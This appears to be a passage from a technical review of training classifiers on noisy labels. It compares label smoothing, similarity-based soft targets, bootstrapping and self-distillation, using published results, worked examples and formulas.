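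| Classifier and target | No added noise | 6% | 12% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one-hot | 68.2% | 59.5% | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| LSTM, even smoothing | 70.2% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 49.9% |
| LSTM, Label Confusion Model | 72.4% | 65.7% | 63.9% | 51.8% |
| BERT, one-hot | 88.5% | 87.0% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| BERT, even smoothing | 88.6% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| BERT, Label Confusion Model | 89.0% | 87.9% | 85.8% | 79.8% |

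The Label Confusion Model has the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over uniform label smoothing does not grow steadily with the noise. With the LSTM, the lead is 2.3 points without added noise, 4.2 at 6%, 3.8 at 12% and 1.8 at 30%. With BERT, it stays between 0.4 and 0.5 points. If the method helped mainly by protecting against wrong labels, its lead should grow as their number rises.

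Part of the lead without added noise could come from errors already in the data. *Noise Learning for Text Classification* puts the share of wrong labels in commonly used text datasets at 0.61% to 15.77%, and an audit described earlier found wrong labels in at least 1% of the 20 Newsgroups test messages. Random variation could also explain part of the lead. The results for the noisy datasets have no measure of spread, and they look uneven. The first 6% of noise lowers the one-hot LSTM's score by 8.8 points, and the next 6% lowers it by only 2.0.

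Guo and colleagues do not state whether they kept the test labels clean. They usually merged a dataset's training and test parts and split them again at random, so the noise could have reached the test labels. It probably did not, because BERT scored 79%, and even a perfect classifier would agree with only about 70% of the test labels if 30% of them were wrong at random.

They also trained the LSTM on subsets of 20 Newsgroups, without added noise, to see whether the method helps more when the classes are similar. The hard eight-topic subset, 8NG-H, has four topics on computers and four on science. The hard four-topic subset, 4NG-H, has cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey. The topics in the easy subsets, 8NG-E and 4NG-E, come mostly from different groups.

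| Subset | One-hot | Label Confusion Model | Gain in points | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8NG-H (similar) | 77.5% | 79.7% | 2.22 | −10% |
| 8NG-E (dissimilar) | 82.9% | 83.6% | 0.72 | −4% |
| 4NG-H (similar) | 90.5% | 91.5% | 0.98 | −10% |
| 4NG-E (dissimilar) | 92.8% | 92.5% | −0.24 | +3% |

The method removed a larger share of the errors on the hard subsets, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the accuracies. Its larger gains there are therefore not explained simply by the greater room for improvement. This is the best evidence in the paper that similarity matters. However, the test did not include smoothing that spreads probability evenly, which might also help more on hard subsets.

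Across five text datasets and five classifier versions, the Label Confusion Model raised accuracy in 22 of 25 cases, but by more than a percentage point in only three. In a small test on images of clothing, accuracy was 89.3% with one-hot targets, 90.1% with uniform smoothing and 90.3% with the Label Confusion Model, so uniform smoothing alone achieved most of the gain.

### How much probability moves, and where it goes

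The comparison on 20 Newsgroups also differs in the amount of smoothing. Guo and colleagues do not report how much probability their targets take off the recorded label, but the formula sets limits. The confusion probabilities c lie between 0 and 1, so with λ = 4 and 20 classes the target must fall within the range calculated here:

| Target | Recorded class | Most similar class | Each remaining class |
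|---|---|---|---|
| Even smoothing, rate 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model, c entirely on the recorded class | 88.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Model, c split between the recorded class and one other | 82.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Model, c equal for all classes | 74.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Model, c entirely on one other class | 72.5% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

The Label Confusion Model therefore moves 11% to 28% of the probability off the label, compared with 9.5% for the baseline. Smoothing that spreads probability evenly would need a rate of 0.12 to 0.29 to move as much.

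The preference for similar classes is also weak. Before the final softmax, the scores of any two classes other than the recorded label can differ by at most 1, so the most similar class never gets more than e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of an unrelated one. In the last row of the table, 24 of the 27.5 percentage points taken from the label are split equally among the 18 unrelated classes. If a hockey message is labelled "baseball", its soft target gives hockey a probability of at most 3.6%.

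In this setting, the Label Confusion Model is closer to strong even smoothing than its name suggests. Lukasik and colleagues found on CIFAR that accuracy under noise kept rising as the smoothing rate increased well beyond 0.1, so the extra smoothing could explain much of the LSTM's gain. Rerunning the baseline at rates between 0.12 and 0.29 would show how much of the gain it explains.

The amount of smoothing also seems to matter. In Guo and colleagues' experience, a smaller λ, which means more smoothing, tends to work better when classes are similar or labels contain errors. At λ = 0.5 with 20 classes, the recorded class gets at most 19% of the target probability. With this setting, the LSTM learned quickly at first, but its accuracy began to fall after about ten epochs. Switching to one-hot targets at that point prevented the fall and improved accuracy further.

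They add that λ should be at least 0.5 so that the recorded class keeps the highest probability in the target, but the formula guarantees this only when λ is at least 1. With λ = 0.5, a class with c = 0.8 would get a higher probability than a recorded class with c = 0.2. With λ = 4, the recorded class always has the highest probability, so the target can never correct a wrong label.

### Changing only the direction

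Suppose a classifier has three classes, husky, wolf and truck, and that 70 of 100 near-identical husky photos are labelled "husky" and 30 "wolf". Three soft targets all keep 0.70 on the recorded class and differ only in where they put the remaining 0.30. The first gives it all to the other animal, the second splits it evenly between the two other classes, and the third gives 0.28 to truck and 0.02 to the other animal.

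| Target | Loss saved by memorising one wrong label | Husky's lead over wolf in the average target | Test loss if the network fits every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1.20 | 0.40 | unlimited |
| Favours the other animal | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Even | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Favours truck | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.42 |

Favouring the class that annotators confuse with husky reduces the benefit of memorising a wrong label the most, and gives the lowest test loss once the network has memorised everything. However, it also gives husky a smaller lead when the network averages over similar photos. Husky still comes first in every row, but a smaller lead leaves less room for other sources of error.

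The last column follows from the theory of Chen and colleagues, which also covers uneven targets. They conclude that test loss is lowest when the table of soft targets equals the transition matrix. More exactly, the best target for the label "wolf" gives each class the probability that it is the true class of an example with that label. These targets match the transition matrix if the matrix is symmetric and all classes are equally common. The experiments used only symmetric noise, for which it is best to spread probability evenly, so they did not test the advantage of uneven targets. As with even smoothing, the theory predicts the loss but not the accuracy.

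To vary the direction in a real network, Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the hierarchy. They first trained an 18-layer network on photos of 1,010 species, with targets based on the biological tree. The error rate was 44.0% both with one-hot targets and at β = 30, but 55.5% at β = 10. The mistakes at β = 10 were less serious on average, since the smallest group containing both the true and the predicted species had an average height of 2.10, compared with 2.43 for one-hot targets.

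They then rearranged the tree at random and repeated the training with the same values of β. This changed which classes counted as similar but not the amount of smoothing. For several values of β, the error rate was lower with the random tree than with the real one. They suggest that the real tree may keep the network from using some correlations that reduce errors. A simpler explanation, based on the table above, is that targets based on real similarity reduce the labelled class's lead over the classes that the network most easily confuses with it.

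Because this experiment had no added label noise, it measures the drawbacks of favouring similar classes but cannot show the main benefit, which is that memorising wrong labels reduces the training loss by less. The missing experiment would compare a real tree with a shuffled one, at the same β, on labels that annotators or experimenters had confused within groups.

*When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) proposes hierarchy-aware cross-entropy, which uses the hierarchy differently. The network scores every group in the tree as well as every class. The probability of "animal" is its own share plus those of husky and wolf. The target puts a share δ on the recorded class, δ(1 − δ) on its group, and so on up the tree, with the rest on the group that contains everything and none on sibling classes.

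With δ = 0.5, a photo labelled "husky" has a target of 0.50 for husky, 0.25 for animal and 0.25 for the top group, which always has a probability of 1 and so adds no loss. If the network predicts 0.90 for husky, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for truck, the loss is 1.27 when the label is "wolf" and 2.93 when it is "truck", compared with 2.53 and 3.91 under ordinary cross-entropy. The loss for a mistake within a group becomes smaller relative to the loss for a mistake between groups.

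This loss beat ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, by 4.7 points on average over all 18. On NABirds, a dataset of 555 kinds of bird, Chan and colleagues also compared it with even smoothing and with the soft targets of Bertinetto and colleagues:

| Network | One-hot | Even smoothing | Soft targets, β = 10 | Soft targets, β = 30 | Hierarchy-aware loss | Hierarchy-aware loss with even smoothing |
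|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.9% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 60.0% | 67.9% | 73.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30.4% | 40.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.4% | 23.1% | 15.6% | 17.5% | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| Swin-T | 41.5% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% |

Soft targets based on the hierarchy beat even smoothing in only two of the six networks at β = 10 and in none at β = 30. The hierarchy-aware loss without extra smoothing beat even smoothing in three. But the methods again differ in how much they smooth, and some of the gaps in their results cannot come from the targets.

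I would not read much into gaps of a few points in the same paper's results for a simple classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, soft targets with β = 30 take only about a millionth of the probability off the label, so they are practically one-hot, yet accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 96.6% for one-hot targets. Something else in the training must have differed. On NABirds, one difference is that the one-hot scores are the best of four runs at different learning rates.

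Chan and colleagues did not test label noise. The closest evidence comes from *Deep Learning with Label Noise* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which uses a loss similar to theirs for a two-level tree. It sums the predicted probabilities within each CIFAR-100 superclass and weights the superclass and class cross-entropies equally. With 20% to 50% symmetric noise, this raised accuracy at the end of training by 0.9 to 2.1 points over ordinary training. The gain was only 0.4 to 0.8 points with 25% to 55% noise based on a trained network's confusions.

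Their explanation predicts the opposite order. They argue that the superclass is often right even when the class is wrong, which should be more common when similar classes are confused than when errors are random. They did not compare their loss with label smoothing.

### When the similarity map does and does not match the errors

In *Exploiting Class Similarity for Machine Learning with Confidence Labels*, Gare and Galeotti (2021) tested a map that matched the noise exactly. They put the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cat with dog and truck with automobile, and swapped labels only within pairs. The soft target gave 0.6 to the recorded class and 0.4 to its partner. A further 1,000 trusted training labels had targets of 0.95 and 0.05.

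| Target and loss | No noise | 20% pair noise | 40% pair noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, cross-entropy | 94.0% | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| Pair targets, cross-entropy | 92.0% | 88.5% | 72.7% |
| Pair targets, log-projection loss | 90.5% | 90.6% | 89.2% |

At 40% noise, the pair targets equal the transition matrix, which is the best choice for the loss according to Chen and colleagues' theory. But with cross-entropy, their accuracy was 13 points lower than that of one-hot targets, probably because they shrink the true class's average lead over the class it is swapped with. With 40% of labels swapped, that lead is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 for one-hot targets. The pair targets multiply it by another 0.20, which leaves 0.04. So even a correct map of similar classes can lower accuracy if it moves too much probability away from the given label.

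The log-projection loss in the last row works more like forward correction than like a soft target. It takes the logarithm of the overlap Σ_k q_k p_k between target and prediction, and is zero once the overlap is large enough. With the values Gare and Galeotti chose, the loss on an untrusted label is zero whenever the network puts all its probability on the pair, even if all of it goes to the label's partner. The network therefore learns which pair an image belongs to from the untrusted labels, but has to learn which member of the pair is right from the trusted ones. With only 100 trusted labels, accuracy at 40% noise fell to 81.9%, below that of one-hot training.

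The map gave little or no benefit when the noise did not follow it. With 1,000 trusted labels and 40% symmetric noise, the log-projection loss scored 84.1% and one-hot cross-entropy 83.8%, so the gain shrank from 3.4 points to 0.3. At 80% symmetric noise, the log-projection loss scored 32.0%, compared with 41.5% for one-hot training. The pairs were also questionable, since one joined frog with ship.

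The results of Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their learned targets did very well under symmetric noise. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 three times per setting:

| Symmetric noise | One-hot | Even smoothing | Online label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.2% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 62.3% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| 60% | 37.9% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
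| 80% | 18.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% |

The method's lead over even smoothing grew from 1.1 points without noise to 9.5 at 60% symmetric noise, even though a similarity map cannot match noise that ignores class similarity. This is probably because the method adjusts the amount of smoothing automatically. A network trained on noisier labels makes less confident predictions, and averaging these predictions gives softer targets for the next epoch. Comparing the method against even smoothing with its rate tuned at each noise level would test this explanation.

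Favouring similar classes may help more when the classes are close and most of the labels are right. Zhang and colleagues compared the same methods in four networks on four datasets of birds, flowers, cars and aircraft, without adding noise. Online label smoothing beat even smoothing in all 16 cases. Its average gain over one-hot training was 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 for even smoothing. This comparison did not match the amounts of smoothing either.

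Targets based on neighbours fail in a different way, because they assume that most nearby examples have the right label. Lim and colleagues tested this with clustered noise. They chose random centres on a map of the CLIP features and gave every image within a set radius the label of the nearest other class. They compared this with noise near the boundary between classes. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean test labels. The last two columns are versions of one model, which also uses CLIP features. One version trains on a label drawn from an image's nearest neighbours, and the other on the shares of all labels among 100 neighbours.

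| Noise | Ordinary training | One neighbour's label | Shares among 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, near the boundary | 63.4% | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| 35%, clustered | 46.2% | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| 70%, near the boundary | 47.1% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| 70%, clustered | 17.5% | 11.8% | 15.1% |

Using the shares instead of a single label helped in every row, and most at 35% clustered noise, where it added 8.5 points. A neighbourhood of 100 images can reach beyond a small cluster of errors and pick up correct labels. At 70% clustered noise, too many of the neighbours have the same wrong label, and both versions did worse than ordinary training, which reached 27.2% on CIFAR-10 compared with 19.1% for the shares. If a husky and 90 of its 100 neighbours are all labelled "wolf", the husky's target gives wolf 0.93, almost as much as a one-hot target would.

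## Can a model trained on wrong labels supply better targets?

A model trained on wrong labels can supply better targets if it has learned what similar examples have in common without memorising their individual labels. Its prediction for a mislabelled husky then puts most of the probability on "husky", and a second model can train on that prediction instead of the wrong label. In experiments with added label noise, this has raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The gain shrinks when the first model has memorised the errors, and accuracy can fall when the most common label for a class is wrong.

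### Mixing the label with a prediction

Most photos labelled "wolf" do show wolves, so a fixed table of targets, one per label, has to give wolf the highest probability for all of them, including the mislabelled huskies. Targets must depend on the photo as well as the label to give husky the highest probability only for the huskies.

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, took the missing information from the network's own predictions during training. Their target is

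(1 − ξ) y + ξ p

where y is the one-hot target, p is the current prediction and ξ is the weight on the prediction (the paper writes β for 1 − ξ). This is soft bootstrapping. Hard bootstrapping replaces p with a one-hot vector for the network's top class. Their reasoning is that a wrong label will eventually clash with the network's predictions for similar images. A network that gives such labels less weight becomes more accurate, and so gets better at spotting the next wrong label.

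Take the husky photo with predictions of 0.90 for husky, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for truck, and the wrong label "wolf". With ξ = 0.6, the soft target is (0.54, 0.45, 0.01) and the hard target is (0.60, 0.40, 0), so both favour husky. The gradients on the husky logit, where a positive value lowers the logit, are as follows:

| Training target | Labelled "wolf" (wrong) | Labelled "husky" (correct) |
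|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Soft bootstrapping, target held constant | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Soft bootstrapping, as published | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Hard bootstrapping | 0.30 | −0.10 |

If the program treats the soft target as a constant, the gradient is (1 − ξ)(p − y). This scales down the ordinary gradient by the same factor for every label, so one wrong label still cancels nine correct ones. The published loss works better because the prediction in the target is not held constant, so the network can also lower the loss by becoming more confident. Reed and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to penalising the prediction's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Label smoothing has the opposite effect because it penalises confidence.

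Hard bootstrapping can help or harm when classes are similar. Suppose the network predicts 0.55 for husky and 0.43 for wolf, and the label wrongly says "wolf". The gradient on the husky logit is −0.05, so training slightly strengthens the right answer despite the wrong label. But if the network predicts 0.43 for husky and 0.55 for wolf, the gradient with a correct "husky" label is 0.03, so training slightly weakens the right answer. At ξ = 1 the labels have no effect, and a network can reach zero loss by predicting the same class for every photo. Reed and colleagues warn that too much scepticism about labels could produce a "delusional agent". Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, list the bootstrapping loss among methods that tend to do poorly on real data with a high noise rate.

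In distillation, a teacher model first trains on the recorded labels. A student model then trains from scratch on the teacher's predictions for the same examples, sometimes mixed with the recorded labels. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it can't do better just by being a larger or more suitable network.

*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) compares students trained on one-hot labels with students trained on randomly distorted versions of the true class probabilities. The distorted probabilities can be the better targets if the distortion is smaller than the randomness of the labels, so a teacher's probabilities don't have to be exact. For example, if 80% of near-identical husky photos are labelled "husky", a single label's entry for husky is 0 or 1, which typically differs from 0.8 by 0.4. A teacher whose probability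 is typically off by 0.2 gives a more precise target.

### Distillation as label averaging

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out how a student can correct labels that its teacher got wrong. They later published the analysis as *Rethinking Self-Distillation*. It rests on four assumptions:

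- A pretrained network supplies fixed features, and training changes only the final layer, with weight decay. Distillation therefore cannot improve the features.
- Any two examples of the same class have features with correlation c, and any two examples of different classes have a lower correlation d.
- The logits are small enough to replace the softmax function with a straight line, 1/K + z_k/K for K classes.
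- Every class has the same number of examples, n, and every label occurs equally often.

At the end of training, weight decay balances the gradient. The final layer's weights are then a sum over all training examples of each example's features multiplied by the gap between its target and its prediction. The logits for one photo therefore depend on the gap for every training photo, weighted by how strongly the two photos' features correlate. A photo's own label influences its prediction most, followed by the labels of photos from the same class.

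With the straight-line softmax, predictions are a linear function of the targets, and every further round of distillation applies the same function again. The prediction of model t, where t = 1 is the teacher and t = 2 the first student, is the sum of three parts:

a^t × (the recorded label)

(b^t − a^t) × (the average recorded label in the example's true class)

(1 − b^t) × (an equal share for every class)

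The two constants, which the paper calls p and q, depend on the strength of the weight decay, λ:

a = (1 − c) / (K²nλ + 1 − c)

b = (1 − c + n(c − d)) / (K²nλ + 1 − c + n(c − d))

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, and a is smaller, so repeated multiplication by a shrinks the influence of the individual label faster than repeated multiplication by b shrinks that of the class average. The average arises even though the model has no access to the true classes, because photos of the same class have more similar features than photos of different classes.

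For a mislabelled example, the true class gets the highest probability if (b^t − a^t) times its lead in the class average exceeds a^t. Model t therefore classifies everything correctly if, in every class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of each wrong label by more than

1 / ((b/a)^t − 1)

Suppose that 70% of huskies have the label "husky" and 30% the label "wolf", that wolves have the reverse, and that every truck has the right label. The correct label leads by 0.40. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, these are the predictions for a husky labelled "wolf":

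| Model | Lead required | Husky | Wolf | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (t = 1) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| First student (t = 2) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Second student (t = 3) | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Third student (t = 4) | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ninth student (t = 10) | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The teacher predicts the wrong label it was trained on, but the first student predicts the right one, even though it was trained on the teacher's wrong prediction. This correction comes with lower confidence in correct labels. For a correctly labelled husky, the probability of husky falls from 0.75 in the teacher to 0.62 in the first student.

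With more rounds, a^t and b^t approach zero and only the equal shares remain. In the formula, husky always keeps the highest probability, but its lead becomes so small that any randomness in the data or training could reverse it.

The formula assumes that a husky is no more similar to a wolf than to a truck. If wolf features correlate more strongly with husky features than truck features do, wolves' labels also enter the average for huskies and reduce the husky label's lead. In the features Jeong and Chung used for CIFAR-100, the mean correlation was 0.54 within classes and 0.45 between them, but both standard deviations exceeded 0.1, so the assumption holds only on average.

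### Keeping two candidate labels

Jeong and Chung also tested a student with simpler targets, which give a probability of 0.5 to each of the teacher's top two classes and zero to the rest. In their theory, if the correct label is the most common one in each class, the true class is always among the teacher's top two. "Husky" then gets half of every husky's target, while the other half goes to various wrong classes. They conclude that one round is enough for full accuracy, however small the correct label's lead.

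The method needs wrong labels to fall on more than one class, so it fails under pure pair noise. In the husky and wolf example, every husky and every wolf would get a target of 0.5 for husky and 0.5 for wolf, and the student would have no way to tell them apart.

They tested both kinds of student on fixed features from pretrained networks, with three runs per setting. In the uneven noise below, one wrong class is twice as likely as each of the others.

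| Dataset and noise | Teacher | First student | Third student | Two-label student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 70% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 75% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 80% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 85% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, 70% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% | 62.7% |
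| CIFAR-10, uneven, 80% | 42.9% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, 85% | 24.4% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

On CIFAR-100, almost all the gain from ordinary distillation came in the first round. As the theory predicts, the two-label student did best at the highest noise rates, where the correct label's lead is smallest.

On CIFAR-10 with 85% uneven noise, 15% of a class's labels are correct and 17% name the favoured wrong class, so averaging the labels gives the wrong class. Distillation lowered accuracy by more than two points in this case. At 70% noise, the two-label student did worse than its teacher, perhaps because the favoured wrong class was too often the second label.

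The theory correctly predicts the direction of these effects, but not their size. At 85% noise, it predicts 15% accuracy for a teacher that copies its labels, but the real teacher reached 35% on CIFAR-100. It also predicts a jump to full accuracy, but the actual gain was three points. Jeong and Chung chose the weight decay to make b/a about 2 because the effect of distillation is hard to see when the ratio is much larger or smaller. A teacher with better-tuned weight decay might have left less for the student to correct.

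### Giving the recorded label a negative weight

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, compared self-distillation with well-tuned weight decay in linear regression, where the labels are numbers with random errors. They proved that self-distillation with the best ξ can beat the best weight decay, for instance when the true signal is strongest in the directions in which the data vary most. They also found cases where self-distillation gives no improvement.

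A proof for two-class classification covers three ranges of label noise. At low noise rates, the teacher classifies everything correctly. In a middle range, the teacher copies every wrong label and the student corrects them all. Closer to 50%, both copy the wrong labels. In one setting, the proof guarantees that the student makes these corrections at noise rates from 37.5% to 46.1%. The proof assumes that the features are fixed and that those of the two classes are completely uncorrelated, so it doesn't cover similar classes.

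Their most practical suggestion is to set ξ above 1, which gives the recorded label a negative weight. In the husky example, the teacher predicts 0.35 for husky and 0.59 for wolf when the label is "wolf". With ξ = 1.5, the target is 1.5 times this prediction minus 0.5 times the one-hot label, or 0.52 for husky, 0.38 for wolf and 0.10 for truck. Husky now has the highest probability in the target, although wolf has the highest in both the label and the teacher's prediction.

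Jeong and Chung's formula explains why this works. The teacher's prediction contains the recorded label with weight a, and the negative weight on that label offsets it. At ξ = 1/(1 − a), or 1.67 in the example, the two cancel exactly, so every husky gets the same target whatever its recorded label. A larger ξ would penalise the recorded class even when it is correct.

Das and Sanghavi tested different values of ξ with 50% of the labels wrong, again training only the final layer of a pretrained ResNet-34 or VGG-16. The table shows the student's gain over its teacher in percentage points. In the CIFAR-100 rows, wrong labels come from the same superclass as the true class. In the Food-101 rows, they come from the five classes that a teacher trained on clean labels confuses most with the true one.

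| Dataset and network | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | Best ξ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random errors, ResNet-34 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 10.0 (ξ = 1.5) |
| Caltech-256, random errors, VGG-16 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 (ξ = 3.5) |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes, ResNet-34 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 (ξ = 1.2) |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes, VGG-16 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 (ξ = 1.7) |
| Food-101, similar classes, ResNet-34 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 (ξ = 1.2) |
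| Food-101, similar classes, VGG-16 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 (ξ = 1.5) |

The last column makes the method look slightly better than it is because it uses the ξ with the best test accuracy. Still, the gain rose steadily up to ξ = 1 in every row, and in three rows values above 1 added more than a point.

Students still gained accuracy when the errors were between similar classes. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 and ξ = 1, the student gained 4.2 points when the errors stayed within superclasses and 2.1 when they were random. On Caltech-256, it gained 5.8 points with errors between easily confused classes and 8.5 with random ones. But in all these cases the errors are spread over several wrong classes, so the correct label is still clearly the most common even at 50% noise, which would not be true under pair noise. Without added noise, the students were slightly less accurate than their teachers on all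 three datasets.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to limit ξ to 1. For two classes, it proves that a student trained only on its teacher's predictions keeps all the wrong labels when the noise rate is close enough to 50%. But for every noise rate below 50%, some value of ξ gives full accuracy.

### Corrected labels or softer ones?

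A teacher's predictions may have a different top class from the recorded labels, and they also contain probabilities for the other classes. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, separated the effects of these two differences. They calculated the error of a linear classifier on two overlapping spherical clusters with randomly flipped labels, and chose the best weight decay for each round of self-distillation. Because the clusters overlap, no teacher can label every example correctly, whereas a teacher could in the two earlier theories.

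With clean labels, where only the extra probabilities in the soft predictions could help, one round of distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noisy labels, hard pseudo-labels, which are one-hot targets for the teacher's top class, gave nearly the same improvement as soft predictions. Soft predictions had a clear relative advantage when data were scarce or the noise was low, but the gains in those cases were small. In this model, distillation therefore helps mainly by replacing wrong labels with right ones, and a one-hot target does little harm if it names the correct class.

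The gain from distillation was largest for medium-sized datasets. With too few examples, the teacher can't correct the labels, and with very many, it makes few mistakes for a student to avoid. Takanami and colleagues found part of this pattern in CIFAR-10 photos of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped. With features from an 18-layer pretrained network, distillation improved accuracy by about five points at medium sizes and hardly at all at the largest.

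Their calculation also includes the randomness missing from Jeong and Chung's formula. When weight decay is very strong and there are too few examples for how spread out the clusters are, repeating distillation indefinitely reduces the classifier to guessing. The useful signal in the weights peaks within the first few rounds, while the random part keeps growing. Stopping at the peak worked almost as well as tuning all the settings together.

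Unequal class sizes create another problem. Strong weight decay shrinks the classifier's weights but not its constant term, so the constant term pushes most examples into one class. Keeping the constant term at the teacher's value in later rounds largely solved this.

### Smoothing the teacher

If the accuracy of the teacher's top class is what matters, a teacher trained to resist label noise should produce better students. Lukasik and colleagues tested this on CIFAR with 20% symmetric noise, comparing ordinary teachers with teachers trained with label smoothing at α = 0.1 or forward correction. This time they trained the whole network and gave the student only the teacher's predictions as targets.

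| Dataset and network | No distillation | Ordinary teacher | Smoothed teacher | Forward-corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.06% | 63.98% | 64.48% | 66.65% |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.93% | 64.31% | 65.63% | 66.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.44% | 80.44% | 86.95% | 86.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 77.98% | 77.98% | 87.10% | 86.88% |

On CIFAR-100, distillation from an ordinary teacher added 7 to 9 points. Smoothing without distillation added only about 4, so the teacher's predictions were better targets than the equal shares that smoothing gives the classes. Smoothing the teacher as well added another 0.5 to 1.3 points, and forward correction added 2.0 to 2.7.

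The 6.5-point gain from smoothing the teacher on CIFAR-10, from 80.44% to 86.95%, is less certain. In both networks, the results for an ordinary teacher match those without distillation to two decimal places, and the spreads are almost identical. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so the ordinary-teacher column probably repeats the undistilled results. Smoothing the student instead of the teacher also produced 85.72% and 86.98%. If the column is a repeat, most of the 6.5 points may come from distillation itself.

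On clean data, Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing makes a teacher worse at teaching. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing also improved a 56-layer teacher, but its smaller students did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained directly with smoothing.

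Their explanation is that an ordinary teacher's predictions differ between a husky that looks like a wolf and one that doesn't, while a smoothed teacher gives both nearly the same prediction. With clean labels, the teacher has few errors to correct, so most of what it can add is information about these resemblances. With noisy labels, the student gains more from a correct top class than it loses from having less of this information. This could also explain why forward correction did better than smoothing on CIFAR-100, since forward correction resists noise without pushing all the wrong classes to the same probability. No experiment has tested that explanation directly, and the two studies also used students of different sizes.

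### When the teacher has memorised the errors

A teacher that has memorised a wrong label passes it on to the student from a source that looks more reliable, which is called confirmation bias. In Jeong and Chung's formula, weak weight decay brings *a* close to 1, so the teacher's prediction is almost a copy of the label. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.99, a student would correct the label in the husky example only after 30 rounds of distillation, compared with one round at *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8.

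One remedy is to take the targets from a teacher early in its training. Networks tend to learn the common pattern before they memorise exceptions, so an early teacher can still predict "husky" for many huskies labelled "wolf". But it may not have learned the rarer classes yet, and its mistakes on them would then replace correct labels. Stronger weight decay has a similar effect in the formula, because it lowers a more than b.

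Another remedy is to take the targets from a model that has not trained on the example's label. If one teacher trains on half the data and predicts labels for the other half, it can't have memorised the labels it replaces. But splitting the data leaves each teacher with fewer examples, so it may average over too few neighbours. In related work mentioned by Das and Sanghavi, Kaplun and colleagues train several teachers on noisy labels and use them together to label a new dataset for the student.

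Many recent methods use two networks or a slowly changing copy of one. In co-teaching, each of two networks picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on, which helps as long as they don't memorise the same errors. Sun and colleagues object that this requires an estimate of the noise rate, and that a correctly labelled photo may also have a high loss because it is difficult. Their method keeps a label if it agrees well enough with the network's prediction for the photo or for its nearest neighbours. For the other photos, it takes new labels from a "mean teacher", a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's past weights.

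The method then distinguishes two kinds of wrong label. If the photo seems to belong to one of the known classes, the network trains on a set of candidate labels, much like Jeong and Chung's two-label student. If the network's predictions for two altered versions of the photo differ widely, the photo probably shows none of the classes. Any target whose probabilities add up to 1 would then be wrong, so the network learns only which classes the photo does not show.

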